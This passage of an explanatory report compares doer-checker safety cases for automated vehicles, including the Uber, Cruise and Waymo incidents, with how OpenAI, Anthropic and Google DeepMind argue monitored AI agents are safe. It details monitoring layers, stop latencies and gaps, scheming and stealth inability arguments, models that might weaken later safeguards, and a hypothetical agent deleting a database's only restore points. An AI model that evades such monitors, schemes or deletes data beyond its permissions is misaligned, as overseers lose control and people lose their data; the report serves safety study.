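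The engineers can learn about the checker much faster if they don't wait for the doer to fail. Whenever the doer steers around something that the checker did not detect, the vehicle can save the recording. Each recording may reveal an obstacle that the checker cannot see, at no risk to anyone. However, this search cannot find obstacles that both the doer and the checker miss.

### After release

The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles in service. This matters because a fleet released when unknown triggering conditions are judged rare enough will still keep meeting new ones. If one turns up every 2,500 hours, a hundred delivery vehicles running a combined 300,000 hours a year would meet up to 120 in the first year. The rate falls as the list grows, but the manufacturer needs people who can examine two or three a week and decide what to do about each.

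The manufacturer can also use service records to check the numbers in the safety case. At the limit of one needless stop per 1,000 hours, there should be at most about 300 in the year. If the logs contain 500, the estimate was wrong or the streets have changed. The manufacturer can measure how often another vehicle was close behind and replace the assumed 10% with that figure. Missed obstacles are harder to count, because a vehicle that narrowly passes an overhanging ladder without detecting it will not have logged it.

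Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, sees remote assistance as a partial answer to unexpected situations in service, but wants companies to look seriously at how well it works. A remote operator can recognise a ladder at once, but the vehicle must first detect that it needs help and stop safely while it waits, which again requires a working checker.

Some discoveries will be too serious to wait for the next software update. *What's Really Different with AI?* argues that a manufacturer with a good safety culture must be able to ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem. For the delivery vehicles, a milder response may often be enough, such as barring them the same day from the street with the glass door.

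## How have these arguments failed on the road?

The designs of some real vehicles have relied on premises like those in the delivery vehicle's safety case, though the designers may never have written them down. Investigators have examined what happened when one of these premises was false or in doubt.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

For the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and a computer. Between 2000 and 2010, the American road safety regulator NHTSA received 3,054 reports of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. The regulator asked NASA to look for an electronic cause.

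NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes a main system and a monitor, with five fail-safe modes. In one mode, if either of two sensors showed that the driver had released the pedal, the computer cut the fuel to hold the engine below 2,500 rpm, no matter how far the throttle was open.

In later lawsuits, the plaintiffs' experts said that throttle control and its safeguards shared hardware and a software task. If so, one fault could have both opened the throttle and disabled the protection against it, and the safeguards were not independent of the throttle control in the sense ISO 26262 requires. NASA's description partly supports this criticism. The software function that turned pedal position into a throttle command also contained the logic for limiting the throttle when a pedal sensor failed. A second processor could cut power to the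 throttle motor if it detected a serious fault in the main one, but it did not repeat the main processor's calculations. Under the German E-Gas concept, by contrast, a separate program calculates how much torque the pedal position justifies.

NASA had full access to the design and the source code. It identified two hypothetical ways in which the electronics could open the throttle without leaving a fault code:

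- The main processor's software could malfunction in a way that the monitor missed. NASA's engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for such a path and found none.
- Two specific electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal and so bypass every fail-safe mode. NASA found the first of these faults in a pedal from a car whose owner had complained. A "tin whisker", a thin crystal of metal, had partly short-circuited the two sensor signals. But such faults should usually leave codes, and warranty records did not show the expected pattern.

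NASA also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none of the cars accelerated. NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof did not mean it could not happen.

The experts' criticism and NASA's finding are compatible, because a design can lack independence even if that flaw did not cause the reported accidents. Drivers reported about one case of unintended acceleration per 100,000 vehicles per year, so tests on six cars could easily have missed a rare fault. Whatever caused the complaints, a safety case would have needed positive evidence of independence.

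NASA found no electrical path by which the throttle system could disable the brakes, but it found a mechanical link. The brakes' power assistance uses vacuum from the engine, and a wide-open throttle reduces the supply. If the driver pumps the brake pedal, the assistance typically runs out after two or three presses. A fault that opened the throttle could therefore also weaken the brakes, which are the driver's main fallback. In NHTSA's tests, a Camry without the assistance could slow at 0.25 g from 30 mph with the throttle partly open, but the driver had to press the pedal with 112 pounds of force.

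Toyota recalled cars because floor mats trapped the accelerator pedal and because pedals stuck. After NASA's report, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA was considering a rule on brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together, regardless of why the throttle is open.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not predict that she would walk into the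 car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would cause needless, violent manoeuvres, so they programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking. The software was supposed to check the hazard during the pause, or the operator was supposed to take over. The car gave the operator no alert during that second. When the pause ended, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

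The same one-second pause would make the delivery vehicle's checker nearly useless. In that second, the vehicle, moving at 8 m/s, would use up 8 of the 10.4 metres it needs to stop. It would cover the remaining 2.4 metres before its brakes took effect, so in the worst case the engineers allowed for, it would hit the obstacle at full speed.

Uber's car also had a second checker, Volvo's built-in emergency braking, but the car switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake computer had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

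The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. The operator looked up about one second before it. Over the whole trip, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The British guidance for process plants assumes that a person fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. If an emergency had occurred at a random moment of this trip, the chance that the operator was looking away would have been about one in three. That figure excludes slow or mistaken reactions, and she had no alarm to prompt her. She was only one operator, but the NTSB regards her behaviour as typical of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. People are worse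 at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a human monitor, like the software checker in Terrosi and colleagues' simulator, may catch a smaller share of the doer's mistakes as the doer improves.

Uber had made operator inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it replaced its two-person crews with single operators so that it could run more cars, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing them. The false premise was that the operator would be watching and would act within the one second that the software allowed.

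When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed most of this:

- It removed the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact.
- It raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- It changed its radar frequencies and agreed on a priority rule with Volvo, so that Volvo's system could stay on.
- It put two people in each car and installed a camera system that raises an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.
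- It made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

Removing the pause would have achieved little without the faster braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph under the old braking limit, compared with a little over 20 mph under the new one.

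Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it had also reduced its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At the maximum braking Uber allowed before the crash, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and only 9 from 25 mph. At the lower speed, the software can wait to brake until an object is much closer, when the sensors usually give a clearer picture of it. So the result does not show that the new settings would cause few false alarms at 45 mph.

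### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigators' timelines to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi began braking just before it hit her, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

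Cruise's software chose between several programmed responses to a collision, partly based on the type of object and which side of the car was hit, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that the law firm Quinn Emanuel published with its report for Cruise. Cruise says the software wrongly recorded a side impact, which called for a pullover instead of an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

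Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, which makes this a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. The triggering condition was that the pedestrian lay low on the ground and the car's body hid much of her from its lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not detect a person under the car.

The false premise was that pulling over would bring the car to a safe state whenever the software triggered it. Pulling over is often a good response when a sensor fails in traffic, but it is dangerous after a collision if the system has not located the injured person. The industry calls the intended end state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option.

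A much cruder check eventually stopped the car. The trapped pedestrian impeded its motion, so a front wheel began to spin, and the software treated this as a fault. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Wheel slip is a poor sign of a person under a car, but the check did not depend on the collision software correctly identifying what had happened.

Human monitors were again too late. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff to help, even if it blocks the road. He suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis had pushed Cruise's designers towards having the car move at once.

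Evidence from another investigation supports waiting. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) covers needless braking and immobilised cars at Cruise. None of the immobilisations the regulator reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. This finding excludes other harm, such as delays to ambulances, but it gives little reason to move within a fraction of a second.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits before the recall, partly because, according to the state, Cruise had not disclosed at a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise has since closed, so the new software has no long service record.

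### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of the power cut. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests came in faster than usual and formed a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo considers the power cut the main cause of the gridlock.

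Stopping to ask for help is a sensible fallback for one car, because it normally holds up traffic only briefly. The false premise was that help would still come quickly when many cars asked at once. Suppose 20 people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. They can handle the ten requests a minute that come in on an ordinary day. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, but any team can answer only a limited number of requests a minute.

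Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately.

Here, one cause sent many copies of the same car into their fallback. A dependent-failure analysis of the doer and checker in one car would probably not reveal this problem. The safety case for a fleet therefore needs a claim about how many cars can stop at once, and where, before stopping becomes a hazard. It also needs a claim about the longest wait for remote help under the heaviest plausible load.

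During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, had its cars park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and is now revising them for a larger fleet.

If the cars ask for confirmation less often, they lose a check, so Waymo needs evidence that they can drive safely without it. The 7,000 crossings might provide some. If the cars had made all of them without human help and without a dangerous mistake, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that such mistakes occur in fewer than one crossing in 2,300. But Waymo's account does not separate assisted crossings from unassisted ones, or report how many cars got stuck. The information about power cuts is also a new input that all the cars share,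 so an error in it could affect them all at once.

### False alarms and the checker's authority

Developers have good reasons to limit how often a checker intervenes. NHTSA counted 7,632 times that Cruise's cars braked hard, including times when braking was appropriate. It concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or pedestrian. In August 2024, Cruise recalled its whole American fleet to reduce unexpected braking. Less than a year earlier, it had recalled cars for moving when they should have stayed still.

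The pressure to weaken a checker can grow as the doer improves. Suppose the delivery vehicle's checker brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours and the doer needs rescuing once in 100 hours. The checker then makes ten useful interventions for every needless one. If retraining makes the doer a hundred times safer, the same checker makes ten needless interventions for every useful one. Engineers who read the logs will see mostly false alarms, although the checker is no worse and the remaining rescues may be just as important.

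If engineers make the checker less sensitive, it will miss more hazards. They can instead reduce its authority, as Uber did with its pause, but then it may detect a hazard and still fail to prevent the harm. Requiring a person to confirm each intervention adds human error and delay. NASA noted a similar conflict in Toyota's design, which kept a faulty car moving at reduced power because stranding it could create a new hazard.

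The designers of Auto GCAS dealt with this conflict by setting their limit on nuisance interventions first. Before choosing the checker's settings, developers of a road vehicle could similarly decide how many needless stops they can tolerate. If the checker cannot meet that limit without missing too many hazards, the vehicle needs better sensors or a lower speed.

Braking gently while the checker confirms a hazard also helps. Suppose that the delivery vehicle's engineers want to allow one second for confirmation. If the vehicle holds its speed for that second, it needs 18.4 metres to stop instead of 10.4, before any allowance for sensing error or the control cycle. If it brakes at 2 m/s² for that second and then brakes fully, it needs 13.9 metres, provided that the brakes can tighten without further delay. Confirmation then adds 3.5 metres instead of 8, and a false alarm causes only brief,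 gentle braking. The engineers would still have to repeat the 3,000 staged rescues, because the earlier results apply only to a checker that brakes fully at once.

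## How do AI developers argue that a monitored agent is safe?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Developers cannot verify an agent any better than carmakers can verify a learned driver, so, like carmakers, they use monitors to check it. In 2024, they began adopting the safety case from engineering.

That March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed four types of argument in *Safety Cases*:

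- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nothing restrained it.
- Control: the measures around the model, such as monitoring and restricted access, would prevent a catastrophe.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers with a good record judge the system to be safe.

The delivery vehicle's safety case is mainly a control argument. Inability and trustworthiness arguments require evidence about the doer itself, and engineers use a checker to avoid having to gather such evidence about a learned component.

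In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development includes training, during which an agent may already be running code on real computers, whereas a carmaker can train a network on recorded images without endangering anyone. The debate about how to write safety cases is still "nascent", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the leading developers combine the four arguments in different proportions.

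### OpenAI: from containment to alignment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the handling of a model into three stages. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the safeguards that OpenAI mainly relies on in each:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
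| Staff use | Employees use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Outside people and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI accepts that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, when a model has not finished its safety training. At this stage, the company therefore makes a control argument, which relies on containing the model. It trains its most capable models without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary surrounds the whole cluster. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them.

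OpenAI's argument changes when employees start using the model. The model then works outside the isolated environment and can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and relies more on alignment from then on. Unlike the proof for Simplex, OpenAI's argument depends on how well the doer behaves, and it depends on this more as the doer gains access to more systems.

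Before OpenAI lets its staff use a model, it tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of work done with Codex, its programming agent. It also tests how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) groups the evidence into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

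OpenAI employees using Codex must normally also use Auto-Review, which assesses actions that may be dangerous and refers them back to the user. Auto-Review works like a checker if it assesses each action before the agent carries it out. Most of OpenAI's other monitoring raises an alarm for someone to act on.

### How the monitors work

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after a security incident and early signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. An agent's work passes through several stages of monitoring:

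1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a word or part of a word, that it generates.
2. If a classifier finds something concerning, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. They examine the agent's use of tools, any reasoning they can read, and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
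3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system has surfaced the activity.
4. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

Under the last rule, the teams can stop the agent without proof of danger, but they must prove that the alarm was false before they let it continue. A checker treats doubtful commands similarly.

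Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought riskiest. From August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

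By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first three layers are probes that read internal activity, a model-based reviewer, and an investigative agent. The checking therefore depends on learned components too, whereas the delivery vehicle's engineers kept machine learning out of the checker.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides some evidence that such monitors work. It describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI paused staff access to the model in response to unwanted behaviour and added a monitor that reviews the full sequence of steps in a task, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

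OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This test is more relevant than one based on invented mistakes because it used situations in which this model had gone wrong. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks it reran or what share of the misaligned actions the safeguards missed. Even 30 independent reruns without a serious miss would show, with 95% confidence, only that the monitor misses fewer than about one serious case in ten. OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat the same mistake in a rerun.

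OpenAI has since added other tests. Its October account lists simulated attacks, audits of current internal use, and red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat the monitors.

### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job to be stopped. To continue, the agent must request more output from the model, and the software that runs the model refuses if the job no longer has permission. OpenAI is working to remove the delay, which arises because this software stores recent permissions for a short time.

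If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. Similarly, the delivery vehicle's motor controller brakes when no approval arrives. Control Room's halt also works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs, according to 日本時事新聞. Control Room covers all research on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

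Halting the output does not undo what the agent has already done, so the time to reach a decision matters more than the 35 seconds. If detection and review take as long as the August targets allow, the agent can keep working for an hour after the monitors first flag a problem. In one September incident, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for about another two and a half hours.

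### A written argument before training

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

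A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
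4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI puts into effect a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report is a search for defeaters, which should be more thorough when done by someone who didn't write the argument. The vetoes let one unconvinced reviewer stop a run. However, the reviewers all work for a company that wants the model. The guidelines partly address this by opening the safety case to internal oversight bodies and auditors, and by making a senior leader's performance assessment depend on the safety case and the handling of incidents. OpenAI published the procedure while still putting it into practice.

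The automatic pause protects against an alert that nobody notices. It might not have shortened the September incident, because a person started looking within three minutes and the delay came afterwards. The August rule, under which staff pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes, addresses that delay more directly, but only if staff follow it.

### Anthropic: dispositions, abilities and monitoring

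Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes its argument in risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what these reports contain and how outsiders review them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report as a pilot and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

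A report from February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6 shows the structure of the argument clearly. In its summary, Anthropic relies on:

- Dispositions: Anthropic does not believe that the model has dangerous, coherent goals. Alignment audits look for such goals.
- Abilities: Anthropic does not believe that the model is good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.
- Monitoring: internal monitoring and security controls reduce the remaining risk.

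The other two parts of the argument depend on the claim about deception. If a model could deceive its developers well enough, it could pass an audit despite having dangerous goals, and an absence of alarms would not show that it had behaved well. An error about its abilities could therefore undermine all three parts at once, just as the glass door could defeat both the doer and the checker.

Anthropic's monitoring differs from the delivery vehicle's. Its first company-wide risk report, also from February, lists informal observation by staff, monitoring of proposed changes to the company's code, security monitoring, and "offline" monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent. Offline monitoring reviews records of the agent's work without intercepting its actions, so it can lead to a response to a harmful act but cannot block the first one.

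As its models became more capable, Anthropic had to examine their abilities more closely. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, has separate sections on reasoning that the model's text does not reveal, on keeping secrets, and on acting carefully and decisively. The report rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Three days later, Anthropic corrected its description of the tests of its training monitors. Red-teamers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, so the tests did not check whether the rest of the system responded correctly to that component.

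The next major report came out in August. It runs to 186 pages and reveals an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It covers events up to 15 July, as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, reconstructs its reasoning as a sum of three parts:

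total risk = R₁ + R₂ + R₃.

R₁ is the risk that misalignment arises naturally and leads to harm through one of eight pathways Anthropic analyses. R₂ is the risk that it arises naturally and leads to harm some other way. R₃ is the risk from misalignment that a person or another AI model deliberately created.

Anthropic splits R₁ further by type of misalignment and treats the risk from each type as a product of three probabilities. It rates one of the three as high because it has already observed examples, so the argument needs low values for the others. The most important claim supporting those low values is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. As in February, the conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the models cannot do. Much of the rest of the argument depends on claims about the models'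 dispositions, and monitoring appears to matter less than it does in OpenAI's argument for the research stage.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds Anthropic's reasons for thinking that R₂ and R₃ are low unsatisfying. R₂ corresponds to SOTIF's unknown hazardous scenarios, so analyzing the eight known pathways in detail does little to reduce it.

The August report also changed the rating. In its account of the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic says it now considers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low instead of very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Revising a safety case in this way is reasonable, but it is hard to tell how large the revision was because Anthropic does not say what probability "low" stands for.

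The rating had practical consequences. Anthropic said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks.

### Google DeepMind: a model that cannot scheme

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. If the model lacks this ability, DeepMind does not need to prove that the model's aims are good.

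*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) examines this argument using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Six reviewers, including Bloomfield, each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and saw only what it had published.

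The argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a scheming model needs two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth (the ability to evade oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans, and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running). In the second, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The numbering in the table shows how the claims depend on each other, and the last column draws on Barrett and colleagues.

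| Claim | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** When DeepMind uses it internally, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming | Follows from 1 and 2 |
| **1.** Severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness | Follows from 1.1 and 1.2 |
| **1.1** It requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans | Follows from 1.1.1 and 1.1.2 |
| **1.1.1** Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm | None beyond a short argument from past experience |
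| **1.1.2** The model is subject to comparable oversight | No full description of the oversight |
| **1.2** It requires at least basic situational awareness | Two papers, which support only a weaker claim |
| **2.** The model lacks at least one of the two abilities | Follows from 2.1 or 2.2 |
| **2.1** It lacks the necessary stealth | Yes, tests on substitute tasks |
| **2.2** It lacks the necessary situational awareness | Yes, tests on substitute tasks |

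The published tests are all in the second branch. The reviewers consider them thoughtful and praise DeepMind for releasing them so that others can run them. But these stealth tests help only if severe harm requires stealth.

In the tree, the top claim follows if severe harm requires stealth and the model lacks it, or if severe harm requires situational awareness and the model lacks that. Either argument is enough without the other. This redundancy is a strength, but a defeater for claim 1.1 removes the stealth argument completely, however well the model's stealth has been tested. DeepMind would then have to show that severe harm requires situational awareness and that the model lacks it.

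Barrett and colleagues looked for such a defeater in the history of software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls and reached an important system, though nobody had been exceptionally stealthy.

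The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were both accidents, but a scheming model with the same access might cause similar damage with a single change that looked like an honest mistake. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from one incident. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital lost less than half that amount.

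The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not fully specified what it was claiming to be safe. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools, long-term memory and other software that turn a language model into an agent. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

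They applied the three questions that carmakers use to set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Severity is high because DeepMind is concerned with severe harm. Exposure could be high if people use the model throughout Google. Controllability is uncertain because the model might evade oversight. These answers suggest that the claim needs a demanding level of rigour, but DeepMind had not published an analysis of how much rigour it required, or the hazard analysis that would normally support such an analysis.

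One of the reviewers' own risk pathways has no counterpart in the delivery vehicle's safety case. A model in use today could weaken the safeguards that a later model will face, either through sabotage or because staff rely on it too much. The equivalent would be the vehicle's doer helping to write the next version of the checker.

An inability argument also holds only for a limited time. DeepMind treats its test results as valid for models developed before the next scheduled tests. But its developers are working to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these abilities make a product more useful. The reviewers therefore want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

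### What the law requires

Neither European nor Californian law requires a full safety case, but both require developers to document parts of one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must write a framework for managing systemic risks. Before releasing a model, they must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risks, describes the safety margins, and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Barrett and colleagues found no equivalent statement of such conditions in DeepMind's safety case.

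California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, before they release a new frontier model, a transparency report. According to the website TensorFeed, the report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes the assessment of catastrophic risks, and describes the role of any outside evaluators. Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe how to argue that a model meets one.

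Many developers had already adopted safety policies voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these policies, which include conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now uses one set of procedures for both the Californian and the European rules. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight.

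## Which premises of the doer-checker argument hold for a monitored AI agent?

The delivery vehicle's engineers can leave their doer unverified because six premises hold. An AI developer can leave an agent unverified only if the agent's monitor satisfies the same premises, which are easiest to test on a particular agent.

Suppose an agent manages the cloud infrastructure of an AI laboratory. It adds storage, restarts servers, changes firewall settings and decides which experiments run on which machines. The laboratory sets it two rules. It must never delete production data, the data that live services depend on, without a second approval. It must also not undermine the laboratory's research. Three kinds of checker could enforce these rules:

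- A fixed rule sits in a gate, a small conventional program that receives every request to the cloud provider and refuses those that the rule forbids.
- A learned monitor is a second language model that reads the agent's activity and judges whether it is harmful.
- A human reviewer approves or rejects what the agent wants to do.

| Premise | Fixed rule | Learned monitor | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
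| Every action passes through the checker | Yes, if only the gate can give orders to the cloud provider | Only if actions wait for its verdict | Only for the few actions people have time to read |
| Engineers can specify the safety property | For deletion, but not for the research | Only loosely, in words or examples | Only as a matter of judgement |
| The checker is better assured than the agent | Yes | Only by test results | Not by much |
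| The two do not share failures | Largely, if the gate keeps its own records | Doubtful | Not if the person relies on the agent's account |
| A safe state is reachable before harm is done | Usually | If actions wait, or the harm is slow | If actions wait, or the harm is slow |
| The guarantee does not need a well-behaved agent | Yes, if the rule is sound | No | No |

### Every action passes through the checker

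He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, describe how such an agent might destroy backups by mistake. Its job is to keep disk use below 80%, and it finds a backup volume (a virtual disk) that is 95% full. The agent assumes that a folder on the volume named "active" contains backups still in progress, but the folder holds the database's only active restore points. The agent issues a command to delete everything in the folder. The command is correctly written, and the agent has permission to run it.

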